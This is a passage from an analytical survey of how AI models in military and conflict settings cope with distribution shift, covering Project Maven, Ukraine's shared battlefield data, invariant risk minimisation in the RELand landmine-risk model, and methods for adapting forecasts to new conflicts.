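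If the scope had been limited to deserts, users in the Philippines would have known that the earlier accuracy no longer applied, but not what the new accuracy was. Kapusta and colleagues concede that evaluators may be unable to collect enough data to test all foreseeable conditions. They also warn that separate teams can each approve a system within their own field while nobody checks whether deceptive inputs could cause dangerous behaviour.

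According to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the project's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, pushed for the use of minimally tested systems in live wars. He argued that only use on the battlefield would improve the software and teach soldiers when to trust it. This argument has some merit, because only real operations produce data from the distribution that matters. But operational use is a poor substitute for testing. Errors in a live war can kill people, and targets the system misses go unrecorded unless someone searches the same area by other means, so users can see many of its false alarms but few of its misses.

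### How far Ukraine's data carry

Since the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has built probably the largest collection of labelled battlefield images that foreign companies can use. In January 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported on the Dataroom, a secure system in which Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. The same month, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that front-line data had "extraordinary value" and that allies would be able to train AI on them (*Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, The Straits Times). Germany signed up for access in April.

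Britain followed in August with an agreement on Avengers AI Labs, a platform that Ukraine's defence ministry runs. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than five million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. Up to a dozen British companies may train models on the platform, but they can't download the data, which the ministry anonymises and releases after a delay.

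These images have several advantages over staged collections such as MSTAR. They show equipment in use on a front where soldiers try to hide it. New combat footage keeps arriving, so developers can retrain as the opponent's habits change. Some of the equipment also appears in other wars. The Insider's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к боевым данным для обучения ИИ, управляющего дронами* reports that in March Ukraine sent specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iranian Shahed drones, which Russia also uses against Ukraine. Human experts can adjust to a new place more easily than a fixed model can, but the drone itself should look much the same.

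*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets. Matviyuk's estimate was less than half. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the ministry's covers systems that help people and his covers automatic targeting. Neither has a clear denominator, because nobody can count the targets that went undetected.

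Maven's record is a reason not to expect too much from data collected in Ukraine, since its algorithms failed when they were moved from desert to jungle and again in Ukraine. Data from Ukraine reflect that front's fields, tree lines, winters and Russian vehicles. In 2023 the United States began a separate effort to collect images of Chinese vessels for a possible war over Taiwan, and drone photographs of tanks in Ukraine would have been of little use for that. The first planned British application differs even more from the front in Ukraine. Antoniuk reports that it will protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". People outside a British base look different from soldiers at the front, and so few of them are hostile that even a small false-alarm rate would make most alarms false.

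The data are less varied than the number of frames suggests. The Insider mentions millions of images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Suppose five million frames came from 50,000 flights, with 100 frames each, and the correlation between a model's losses on two frames from the same flight was 0.3. By the same formula as for cells within municipalities, a test set of these frames would estimate the model's average loss about as precisely as 163,000 independent frames. That would still be a large sample, but all of the flights took place in one war against one opponent.

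The delay before release protects soldiers, but it also means that outside developers train on the opponent's older methods. Livingstone doesn't say how long the delay is. A few weeks could matter a great deal for learning how crews conceal a tank, though it would hardly matter for learning the tank's shape.

The Ukrainian data are therefore likely to be most useful for recognising the same equipment elsewhere, and less useful for dealing with new backgrounds or an opponent with different habits. Neither Livingstone nor Antoniuk reports a test of this. A test would need labelled footage from another theatre and two models, one trained with the Ukrainian data and one without.

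### Synthetic images

Developers can generate artificial images when real ones are scarce. Defense One's article explains that this appeals to armed forces because nobody can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle at will, whereas a driverless car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians. A simulator can show the same launcher in snow, at dusk and from directly above, with each image correctly labeled.

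Simulation could also have helped explain the Air Force's result. The testers could have changed only the angle, then only the sensor, then only the number of missiles, and measured how much each change contributed. Brown and colleagues recommend using simulated data to add scenarios that are missing from a test set.

However, simulated images have their own distribution. Metal may reflect too evenly, noise may be too regular, or every launcher may appear against the same few backgrounds. A classifier can learn these regularities, which are absent from real images. If the test images come from the same simulator, the classifier will score well even if it does much worse on real images.

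Evaluators need real images to measure this gap. They can train one model on synthetic images and another on real ones, then compare the two models' accuracy on the same real images. Defense One's article describes synthetic data as an increasingly common remedy but gives no such comparison for any military system, so readers can't tell from it how well the remedy works. The comparison is hardest when synthetic data are most needed, because a developer who has no real images of a missile for training usually has none for testing either.

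## Training a model for a conflict it has not seen

Developers often have to build a model for a place they have no data from, so they train it on data from other places. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all of those data. Developers can instead minimise the error in the place where the model does worst, or look for relationships that hold in every place.

### Average error and worst-case error

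Suppose environment e supplies a share a_e of the training rows, and a model f has an average loss of R_e(f) there. ERM minimises

Σ a_e R_e(f)

so a war with nine times as many rows as another counts nine times as much. Group-robust training ignores the shares and minimises the loss in whichever environment is worst for the model:

max R_e(f), over all training environments e

Suppose 90% of the rows come from countries at war and 10% from countries with a long peace. Model A is wrong on 5% of the wartime rows and 40% of the peacetime rows, so its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Model B is wrong on 10% and 15%, for an average of 10.5%. ERM selects A because its average error is lower. Group-robust training selects B, whose worst group error is 15% instead of 40%.

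Which model does better depends on the mix of cases. If a share q of them comes from countries with a long peace, A's error is 5% + 35% × q and B's is 10% + 5% × q, so B is better once q exceeds one in six. B's error is also at most 15% for any mix of the two groups, which is an advantage when the mix isn't known in advance. But this limit doesn't apply to a new conflict where the inputs relate to the outcome differently than in either group.

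Developers usually train such a model by giving each environment a weight and, after each step, raising the weights of the environments with the highest loss. Small environments make this unreliable. Mueller and Rauh counted an average of only two to three conflict onsets per country, so if every country is an environment, one may have the highest loss by chance, and the model will overfit to its few onsets. An environment that is hard for every model is also a problem. If reporting in one war is so poor that no model can get below 30% error there, lowering the error in the other wars below 30% does not improve the group-robust training objective.

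### Invariant risk minimisation

A group-robust model can still rely on a relation specific to the training wars if it improves predictions in the war where the model does worst. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that is meant to remove such relations. Distance to a coca field, for instance, helps predict mines in Colombia but not in a war without a drug trade, so IRM should make a model trained on both wars rely on other inputs.

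*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) formally defines an invariant model. A model consists of a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. The model is invariant if, given Φ, the same w has the lowest possible risk in every training environment. IRM looks for the invariant model with the lowest total risk.

Finding this model exactly is hard, because every change to Φ also changes the best classifier in each environment. Developers therefore usually add a penalty to ordinary training and minimise

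Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·f)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1

The terms have the following meanings:

- R_e(f) is the average loss in environment e, as in ERM.
- f(x) is the model's score for a case, before a formula converts it into a probability.
- w is now a single number that multiplies every score. Halving it would make all the probabilities less extreme, and w = 1 leaves them as they are.
- ∇_w R_e(w·f) is the slope of the loss as w moves away from 1. If it is zero, no rescaling of the scores would improve the model in environment e.
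- ‖ ‖² squares the slope, so overconfidence and underconfidence both count as faults.
- λ sets the price of those faults. With λ = 0, only the ordinary losses remain.

For log loss, the usual loss for probabilities, the slope is the average of (p − y) × f(x), where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a mined cell and 0 for a safe one. Suppose a model gives a group of cells a score f(x) of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability of mines. In one environment, 90% of these cells are mined, so their slope is (0.9 − 0.9) × 2.2 = 0. In another, only 40% are mined, so the slope is (0.9 − 0.4) × 2.2 = 1.1 and the penalty is 1.21λ. To avoid the penalty without losing accuracy, the model needs inputs that give the right probability in both environments.

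A model can also avoid IRM's penalty without learning anything, by giving every case a score of 0, or a probability of 50%, which makes the slope zero everywhere. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) contains a likely example, from a test with coloured handwritten digits in which colour predicts the answer in training but misleads in testing. ERM had an average loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in testing. One implementation of IRM had 0.69 in both, which is the log loss of answering 50% every time. This model had probably learned nothing, and did better than ERM in testing only because ERM was confidently wrong.

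IRM doesn't always have this result. In a second version of the test, another implementation of IRM had a test loss of 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an "oracle" model, which indicates the loss that was achievable.

### How RELand estimates landmine risk

False alarms are expensive in demining. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025*, half of the mined areas that teams cleared in Colombia in 2024 turned out to contain no anti-personnel mines. RELand, the Colombian system, applies invariant risk minimization (IRM) to this problem. It is meant to support the non-technical survey, in which deminers use records and interviews to decide which land to investigate.

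For each 500-metre cell in the 15 Antioquia municipalities described earlier, Dulce Rubio and colleagues collected 70 inputs. Some indicate the past presence of armed groups, such as distance to coca crops, mining sites and the oil and power lines that guerrillas often attacked. Others describe terrain, climate, population and distance to roads or schools. For inputs that change over time, such as population, they used data only up to 2012, when demining operations began.

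The remaining inputs come from Colombia's record of about 38,000 landmine events since 1990. These are the most useful because deminers tend to find mines near places where people have already reported them. Current practice relies on the same pattern, but it sends teams to many places that turn out to be safe and misses minefields with no reported events.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues divide cells into two environments according to whether nearby past events correctly predict mines. A cell is "easy" if it is mined and has past events nearby, or if it is safe and has none. A cell is "hard" if it has past events nearby but no mines, or mines but no past events nearby. In the experiments, "nearby" means within 500 metres. IRM penalises a model whose scores suit one environment but not the other.

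The model is a small version of TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. A mask sets the weights of many inputs to zero, and two blocks of the network then each add to the risk score. The mask is the same for every cell, so deminers can see which inputs matter overall. They asked for this because they have to explain to communities why they clear one area before another.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three test protocols:

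- **Within Antioquia.** They trained on 14 municipalities and tested on the fifteenth, with each municipality taking a turn.
- **In another department.** They trained on all 15 and tested on five municipalities in Bolívar.
- **In another department after fine-tuning.** They trained the Antioquia model further on four of the Bolívar municipalities and tested it on the fifth, again in turn.

### Results within Antioquia

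The table gives averages over the 15 municipalities, with standard deviations in brackets. AUROC is in per cent, so 50 is chance. The last column is the number of safe cells that the model ranks above a mined cell, averaged over all mined cells.

| Model | Training | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Safe cells ranked above a mined one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, distance to nearest past event only | ERM | 86.4 (11.5) | 17.1 | 227 |
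| Standard neural network, all inputs | ERM | 89.3 (11.8) | 27.7 | 198 |
| Standard neural network, all inputs | IRM | 94.2 (3.4) | 31.7 | 107 |
| TabNet | ERM | 92.3 (5.5) | 26.4 | 133 |
| RELand | IRM | 92.9 (4.4) | 29.0 | 132 |

IRM raised the standard network's AUROC from 89.3 to 94.2 and reduced its spread across municipalities from 11.8 to 3.4. The smaller spread may matter more to deminers than the higher average, because they work in one municipality at a time and can't tell in advance whether the model will fail there.

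However, a single municipality could account for most of the difference. If the ERM network had scored 92 in 14 municipalities and 48 in one, its average would be 89 and its standard deviation about 11. The 95% interval for the gain of 4.9 points runs from about −1.3 to 11.1 if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Comparing the networks within each municipality would probably give a narrower interval, because both were tested in the same places.

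RELand does slightly worse than the standard network with IRM, which Dulce Rubio and colleagues accept because they can explain RELand's predictions. RELand does only slightly better than TabNet, which uses ERM. Changing the network while keeping ERM raised AUROC by 3.0 points, more than half the gain from IRM.

In the AIhub article *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, Dulce Rubio (2024) says that RELand cuts false alarms and clearance time by half. The figure refers to the last column, which gives the number of safe cells ranked ahead of a typical mined cell. RELand has 132 and the single-input logistic regression, which represents current practice, has 227, a reduction of 42%. The column does not measure clearance time. A team that wants to clear a whole municipality also has to reach the lowest-ranked mined cell, and clearing the mined cells takes the same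 time in any order.

### Results in Bolívar

Bolívar is a harder test because none of the training data come from that department. The next table shows the results before and after fine-tuning, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | AUROC | Precision-recall area | AUROC, fine-tuned | Precision-recall area, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, distance to nearest past event only | 90.0 (5.7) | 13.1 (19.5) | 91.1 (6.1) | 13.3 (19.4) |
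| Standard network, all inputs, ERM | 87.8 (9.3) | 3.9 (6.8) | 79.0 (25.7) | 4.3 (5.1) |
| Standard network, all inputs, IRM | 91.8 (2.4) | 4.7 (7.7) | 90.5 (6.0) | 3.3 (4.1) |
| TabNet | 93.9 (7.1) | 5.9 (3.0) | 95.0 (3.4) | 2.7 (3.4) |
| RELand | 93.7 (1.2) | 10.4 (12.4) | 94.9 (2.6) | 2.9 (4.3) |

IRM again raised the standard network's AUROC, from 87.8 to 91.8, and reduced its spread. The four-point gain is smaller than its standard error of about 4.3, which is large because the Bolívar data cover only five municipalities. TabNet trained with ERM had about the same average AUROC as RELand but a much larger spread.

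The network with only one input, the distance to the nearest past event, had the best precision-recall score, 13.1. RELand scored 10.4 and the others scored less than 6. This ranking is very uncertain. One municipality with a score of 48 and four with 4.4 would give the same average and spread as the one-input network's results, so its lead may depend on a single place.

Precision-recall scores also can't be compared between the two departments, because a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which is 1.6% in Antioquia and 0.42% in Bolívar. For example, a cut-off that catches half of the mined cells and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would have a precision of 29% at Antioquia's base rate and 10% at Bolívar's. RELand's score fell from 29.0 to 10.4, so the lower base rate could explain the entire drop.

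Fine-tuning raised RELand's AUROC by about one point and reduced the number of safe cells ranked above a mined one from 247 to 174, but it lowered the precision-recall score from 10.4 to 2.9. The model therefore ranked mined cells better on average but put fewer of them at the top of the list, where deminers would start. For the standard network with ERM, AUROC fell and results became much more erratic. With a base rate of 0.42%, four municipalities contain few mined cells, and a large network can easily overfit them.

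Even the original Bolívar test doesn't show how RELand would do in a new war, because both departments were part of the same Colombian conflict and the same national system recorded their landmine events. Combatants in another country may place mines differently, and there may be no reports of past events.

### Environments that depend on the answer

In most uses of IRM, an environment is a source of data, such as a hospital or a country. In RELand, assigning a cell to an environment requires knowing whether the cell is mined. This doesn't leak labels into the test, because only training uses the environments, but it changes what the IRM penalty means.

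Suppose 160 of 10,000 cells are mined. Of these, 100 have past events nearby and 60 do not, and 500 safe cells also have past events nearby. Among cells with past events, all 100 in the easy environment are mined and none of the 500 in the hard environment are. Past events therefore predict mines perfectly in the easy environment, and the relation is reversed in the hard one. This is true by definition and would be true for any input used to define the environments in this way. The share of cells that are mined also differs by a factor of ten, at 1.1% in the easy environment and 10.7% in the hard one.

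A model that was invariant across these environments would have to ignore nearby past events, but RELand relies on them more than the same model trained with ERM does. The number of past events within 500 metres accounts for 11.3% of RELand's total input importance, compared with 5.5% under ERM. RELand relies less on most of the other historical inputs, so the average importance of all seven still falls from 3.7% to 3.0%. Dulce Rubio and colleagues expected the high figure for nearby events because that input separates their environments, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that IRM removes unstable relations.

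The penalty discourages extreme scores that turn out to be wrong, so it may also have helped by protecting a flexible network from overfitting, however the cells are divided into environments. One could test this by assigning cells to two environments at random. If the gain remained, it would not be due to the distinction between easy and hard cells.

The paper also defines the hard cells in two conflicting ways. Its method section uses the definition given above. Its experiments section defines a cell as difficult if it is mined and has past events within 500 metres, or if it is safe and has none, but those are the easy cells. The same sentence then describes the hard cells correctly in words, so this is probably a slip. The published code should show which definition the experiments used.

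### Which inputs and labels carry over

RELand's good results in Bolívar depend heavily on the record of past events. In Antioquia, the standard network had an AUROC of 87.5 using only the distance to the nearest event, and 78.8 using the geographic and social inputs without that distance. In Bolívar, the distance alone gave 90.0, and adding the other inputs under ERM lowered this to 87.8. Either some of those inputs were related to mines differently in Bolívar, or the network had overfitted to them in Antioquia. Training with IRM instead raised the AUROC with all the inputs above 90.0, but leaving out the added inputs also avoided the loss.

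A system without records of past mine events did much worse on unseen ground. In *Desk-AId*, Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues (2024) trained models on 12,098 recorded hazard areas in Afghanistan, using inputs such as elevation, population density and distance to roads and past fighting. In a test across the whole country, their best model had an F1 of 0.9. When they removed a remote area of 360 square kilometres from the training data and tested on it, the best AUROC was 0.64, or 64 on the scale used for RELand.

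The two scores use different measures, but the first also came from an easier test. Afghanistan's records show where deminers confirmed mines but not where they confirmed there were none, so Cirillo and colleagues drew their "safe" points at random from the rest of the country. Many were far from any minefield, so a model could score well by separating remote land from the kinds of places deminers had surveyed. On points between 50 metres and 5 kilometres from a recorded hazard, the same model scored only between 0.49 and 0.57. Cirillo and colleagues also drew two points from every hazard area. Unless they kept each pair together when splitting the data, three-quarters of the mined test points had the other point from the same hazard area in the training data.

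Training on safe points close to minefields improved the results near minefields but worsened them in the rest of the country. A mixture of near and distant points was the best compromise. No training objective could have made up for the missing negative labels. Antioquia is unusual in having negative labels, because deminers had finished their work there.

Even those labels can become outdated. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS, 2025) reported that 27 areas in Colombia formerly declared free of mines had new contamination or incidents, as did 46 municipalities that had not been affected before. Armed groups there also increasingly use drones to deploy explosives, which may not land in the same kinds of places where people bury them by hand. A relation that was stable across every department before 2012 may therefore no longer hold.

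### From risk scores to work in the field

Deminers can't work through a list of isolated cells, because they have to move people and equipment safely between sites. Dulce Rubio describes a further step that turns RELand's scores into compact areas. Selecting cell i brings a reward equal to its risk r_i, and selecting cells i and j together brings a bonus of

√(r_i r_j) × exp(−k × distance between them)

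where k determines how quickly the bonus shrinks with distance. The program chooses the cells with the largest total reward that fit the budget. This makes sense in practice, but it means that AUROC evaluates the ranking of cells and not the plan that teams receive.

The Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines began using RELand in August 2023 in two municipalities that nobody had surveyed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Each Year, Landmines Kill Residents of War-Torn Countries* reports that by the end of that year the campaign had found three mines in a region where RELand predicted many and none in a region where it predicted few. The campaign had found no more in either region by May 2024.

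This agrees with the prediction but is very weak evidence. Mines cluster, and all three were in one priority area, so they may amount to a single discovery. If the two regions had been equally likely to contain it, RELand would have been right half the time by chance. Dulce Rubio and colleagues also report that residents of one municipality asked for priority in two areas that the model had flagged. This is reassuring, but the model would save no time if it only confirmed what residents already knew.

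In November 2024, Dulce Rubio expected the full field results within six months, but they do not seem to have appeared. In 2025, the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) wrote in *AI innovation transforms mine action* that RELand had reduced false alarms and sped up land release in Colombia, but it gave no figures. A useful report would give the number of cells searched, the number found to be mined and the hours spent, both for RELand and for a plan based only on past events. It would also need searches in a random sample of low-risk cells, since otherwise nobody would learn of the mines the model missed.

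When UNOPS took the approach to Afghanistan, it used a model trained on finished Afghan operations rather than relying on transfer from Colombia. Collins, Fragniere and Dulce Rubio (2024) describe the model in *Advancements in Mine Action*. It predicts whether deminers will confirm or cancel a suspected hazard area by averaging the predictions of a random forest, another method based on decision trees, and a neural network. Of the 10% of validation areas with the highest scores, 99.07% were contaminated. This figure is hard to judge because Collins and colleagues don't give the base rate. If deminers confirm nine in ten suspected areas, choosing areas at random would already get about 90%. Dulce Rubio reports that the system had identified 81 areas for priority work, but not what deminers found there.

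Even a good model leaves errors that only fieldwork can remove. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) used the RELand data with standard models and no IRM, and looked at the municipality of Granada, where about 10% of cells were contaminated. If deminers went to the 10% of cells that the best model ranked as riskiest, 39% of those cells would be mined, compared with 35% for logistic regression. If they could first inspect another 10% of cells, chosen by predicted risk, the best model's figure would rise to 70%. Inspecting cells at random would raise the figure for logistic regression only to 39%.

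The inspections help most for cells near the cut-off, because a cell with a very high risk is worth clearing anyway and one with a very low risk is unlikely to be mined. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues show that teams should clear a cell without inspection if its risk exceeds

1 − (cost of inspection ÷ cost of clearance)

provided the budget covers all such cells. If inspection costs a fifth as much as clearance, the threshold is 80%. The rule assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct, which is doubtful in a new place. Granada's base rate was about six times the average for the 15 municipalities, so a model trained on the others could rank its cells well but still give probabilities that were much too low.

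### Evidence from benchmarks and theory

Outside conflict research, special methods for domain generalisation have had disappointing results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and group-robust training, on seven image datasets under the same conditions. ERM performed at least as well as the best methods then known. Results were similar on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark with more realistic shifts, such as satellite images from countries left out of training. Accuracy fell in new environments, and the special methods its creators tried did not close the gap.

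DomainBed also showed how much a model's accuracy depends on the way researchers choose its settings, such as λ in IRM. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% when they chose settings on spare data from the training environments and 63.8% when they held out one training environment at a time. It rose to 68.9% when they used data from the test environment, which a developer facing a new conflict doesn't have. This five-point range is larger than many claimed improvements. The RELand scores come from the municipalities on which Dulce Rubio and colleagues compared versions of their model, so if they also chose settings there, the scores are somewhat too high.

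Carefully tuned ERM can also outperform newer methods. *ERM++* (2023) adjusted the length of training, the use of validation data, the initial weights and the regularization. Across five datasets, this improved on earlier ERM results by more than 5% with one type of network and more than 15% with another, and outperformed all the leading alternatives. A gain over ERM is therefore convincing only if the researchers tuned ERM just as carefully. In Bolívar, TabNet with ERM matched the AUROC of RELand with IRM, so the standard network may also have been too weak a baseline.

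Dulce Rubio and colleagues note that no popular method consistently beats ERM on images and that results differ between kinds of data, so success may depend on the type of shift and on knowledge of the field. Their point is fair, since none of DomainBed's image datasets resembles a table of landmine risks.

One theoretical reason IRM often disappoints is that a model can pass its test while relying on inputs whose relation to mines is unstable. Suppose input A raises the average score of mined cells by 2 in one department and by 1 in another, while input B raises it by 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Neither relation is invariant, but the sum of A and B raises the score by 3 in both departments, so a model that uses the sum passes the test. In a third department, both effects could be negative, and the model would rank safe land above mined land.

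More generally, a weighted sum of d unstable inputs looks invariant only if it satisfies one equation per environment. With E environments, that gives E equations in d unknown weights, which usually have a solution if d is at least E. Developers therefore need more environments than unstable inputs in this simple linear setting. RELand has 70 inputs and two environments, so as few as two unstable inputs could mislead it. Using the 15 municipalities as environments would allow for up to 14 unstable inputs and avoid defining environments by the answer.

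*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that a flexible model can match the ideal invariant model on almost all of the training data and nearly satisfy the penalty, yet behave exactly like an ERM model on inputs far from those data. A new war is likely to produce such inputs, and a developer could hardly detect the problem from the training environments alone.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, IRM minimises the largest risk over all environments, including those absent from training. The proof applies to the exact version of IRM, which requires the same classifier to be the best in every training environment. Developers mostly use a penalty that only approximates this requirement.

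### Invariance or more varied data

The strongest reason to try IRM is that it can, in principle, detect an unstable relation from very few environments, which is valuable for conflict data because wars are few. Suppose the effect of an input is 2 in one country and 1 in another. ERM learns a value of about 1.5 and applies it in a third country, where the true effect may be −1. IRM should detect the difference between 2 and 1 and reduce the model's reliance on the input. In Bolívar, the extra inputs harmed the standard network under ERM but not under IRM, which is consistent with IRM limiting the damage from unstable relations.

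With more varied data, ERM can achieve much the same result. If the training data came from 20 countries where the effect of the input was scattered around zero, ERM would learn an effect close to zero. ERM also doesn't require developers to define environments or choose λ, which they can't tune properly without data from the new place. But the additional data have to come from different conflicts, because another thousand cells from Antioquia would only make the estimate for Antioquia more precise.

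Invariance can also reduce accuracy where conditions stay the same. A model trained to work in both Colombia and a country without coca would have to drop distance to coca fields as a predictor, even though it helps in Colombia. An organisation that works only in Colombia would get more false alarms and have no use for the added robustness. ERM keeps such local relations, and a random forest can restrict them to cases where other inputs indicate that they hold.

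For landmines, researchers could compare the two approaches on more than one war. Colombia and Afghanistan keep their demining records in the same information system, and finished operations in both countries include areas that deminers confirmed and areas they cancelled. Researchers could treat each country's provinces or departments as environments, train one model with ERM and another with IRM, and test both in a third country. The record of landmine events that made RELand accurate would be the hardest input to match, because it depends on decades of reports from soldiers and civilians that a country just emerging from war may not have.

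## Adapting a model with data from the new conflict or period

Developers who build a model without data from a conflict usually get some later. Satellite images, population maps and news reports tend to come first, then a rough estimate of how common the outcome is, and finally labels for individual cases. Each allows a different correction.

### Unlabelled inputs and importance weights

Unlabelled inputs reveal which kinds of case are more common in the new place. Importance weighting uses this to make the old training data resemble it. Each old case gets the weight

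w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and training minimises the weighted average loss. Multiplying P_old(x) by the weight leaves P_new(x), so if the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both places, then

E_old[w(x) × loss(f(x), y)] = E_new[loss(f(x), y)]

Nobody knows the two probabilities for something as complex as an image, so developers usually train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, an input to which it assigns a probability p of being new gets the weight p / (1 − p).

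The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in the new place must also occur in the old data. If no training image shows snow, there are no snowy images to weight more heavily. A second classifier that separates old from new almost perfectly is a sign that overlap has failed. This can easily happen with conflict data, where terrain and GDP can be enough to identify the country.

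Even with overlap, weighting has a cost. Take 1,000 labelled image patches, 900 from dense cities and 100 from villages, and a new region where 45% of patches are urban and 55% are rural. The urban patches get a weight of 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 and the rural ones 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. The number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.5² + 100 × 5.5²) = 308

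Weighting effectively discards two-thirds of the sample, and it makes one mislabelled village patch as harmful as 11 mislabelled city patches. It is most worthwhile when the model is too simple to fit both cities and villages. A flexible model with enough data can learn both, so weighting may only add noise.

### A new base rate

After a label shift, the new base rate is enough to correct a model's predictions without retraining. The correction multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0204. A prediction of 50%, which has odds of 1, then has odds of 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.082, or a probability of about 7.5%. The same correction applies to a model trained on artificially balanced data. At the 2.7% damage rate that Dietrich and colleagues estimated for Ukraine, a prediction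 of 90% from balanced data would become 20%.

The corrected prediction can only be as accurate as the estimate of the new base rate. If a survey of 500 randomly chosen places finds violence in 10, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, and the corrected prediction could be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

Neither correction fixes a concept shift. Importance weights change how much each old case counts but not its label. If a developer applied a Colombian landmine model to a war with a static front, weighting would count Colombian cells with similar terrain more heavily, but their labels would still reflect the Colombian pattern. The base-rate correction would raise or lower all the risks together, so the model would still rank land near coca fields highest until somebody added labels from the new war.

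### Recent labels and the training window

Where data on violence go back many years, the forecaster has to decide how many of those years to use. Including older data reduces noise, but those data may reflect relationships that no longer hold, as the decline in the Goldstone model's performance suggests.

The simplest case is an average of the last k years, used to estimate next year's mean level of violence. Let the true mean rise by 2 a year, and let each year's figure vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The years in the average lie 1 to k years before the forecast year, or (k + 1)/2 years on average, so the estimate is too low by 2 × (k + 1)/2 = k + 1. The noise adds a variance of 100/k. The expected squared error is therefore

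(k + 1)² + 100/k

| Years in the average | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| 3 | 16 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 10 | 121 | 10 | 131 |

Three years is best here. With half the drift it would be five or six, and with no drift the longest possible record.

Rare outcomes need long training windows because estimates based on few events are very noisy. For political instability, a three-year window would contain only about five onsets, too few to estimate any coefficient with useful precision. Forecasters of onsets may therefore have to keep decades of data even after the drivers have changed. Forecasters of deaths in ongoing wars can discard old data sooner because they have many more informative observations.

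After a sudden break, it can also be better to keep the old data for a while. If the mean jumps by 10 and then stays there, a ten-year average that includes one new year has an expected squared error of 91, compared with 100 for the new year alone. A year later, the ten-year average has an error of 74, compared with 50 for the two new years alone. Dropping the old years at that point assumes that the forecaster has noticed the break.

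Most forecasters re-estimate their models at regular intervals as new data arrive. Some keep all the old data, and others use a rolling window that drops the oldest month when a new one arrives. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* uses rolling windows and also rescales each input using only its mean and standard deviation up to the forecast date, so later data can't leak in. Mittermaier and colleagues refitted their models for each test year on all the earlier data they could use, but chose the settings only once, on data up to October 2017.

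An alternative is to reduce the weight of old data gradually. In the example with steady drift, halving the weight of data with each year of age gives an expected squared error of 49.3, the same as the three-year window. A slower decline, such as halving the weight every ten years, would keep some information about kinds of war that last occurred decades ago.

Developers who get labels from a new place can also fine-tune an existing model. They start from its weights and continue training on the new cases, usually in small steps and for a short time, so that the model keeps most of what it learned elsewhere. With a neural network, they may retrain only the last layers, which leaves fewer weights to fit. Fine-tuning still doesn't make up for a lack of positive cases. For example, fine-tuning RELand on four municipalities lowered its precision-recall score.

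### A separate model for each country

Fine-tuning starts from the pooled model. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, instead fitted a separate model to each African country. They built these models for an earlier VIEWS competition to forecast the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths two to seven months ahead, for October 2020 to March 2021.

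Each country had at most 368 months of data but about 750 inputs, including economic and political indicators, conflict records and 100 series of GDELT events. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more inputs than months. The elastic net solves this by adding a penalty on the weights β and minimising

average squared error + (λ/2) × [(1 − α) Σβ² + 2α Σ|β|]

The Σ|β| term sets many weights to exactly zero. The Σβ² term spreads weight across correlated inputs, where Σ|β| alone would tend to keep one and drop the rest. Attinà and colleagues set α to 0.5, chose λ by cross-validation and fitted a new model for each forecast distance. They used all past months and did not test shorter windows.

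Many countries had too little violence for this approach. It produced forecasts for 35 of 52 countries, but for nine of those the algorithm failed to converge and the forecast was just the country's running average, which leaves 26 countries with a working model of their own. Most of the other 17 had too many zeros or gaps in their data, so the method can't forecast an onset in many of the peaceful countries where one would be most surprising.

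The competition compared nine models with one another and with three reference forecasts. By mean squared error, the dynamic elastic net came fourth on the test years 2017 to 2019 and seventh on the six months that were still in the future when the teams submitted. The drop in rank may exaggerate the decline in accuracy, since the top eight scores were close and six months is a short test. Still, the model for Ethiopia had a notable miss, forecasting fewer deaths over a period in which the Tigray war broke out. Hardly anyone expected that war, so a pooled model might have missed it too.

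The separate models did help when combined with other entries. When the organisers averaged all the entries, leaving out the dynamic elastic net harmed the average more than leaving out any other model at two and four months ahead, at least in the test years. Its errors probably differed from those of the other entries, and a model with different errors can improve an average even if it isn't the best by itself.

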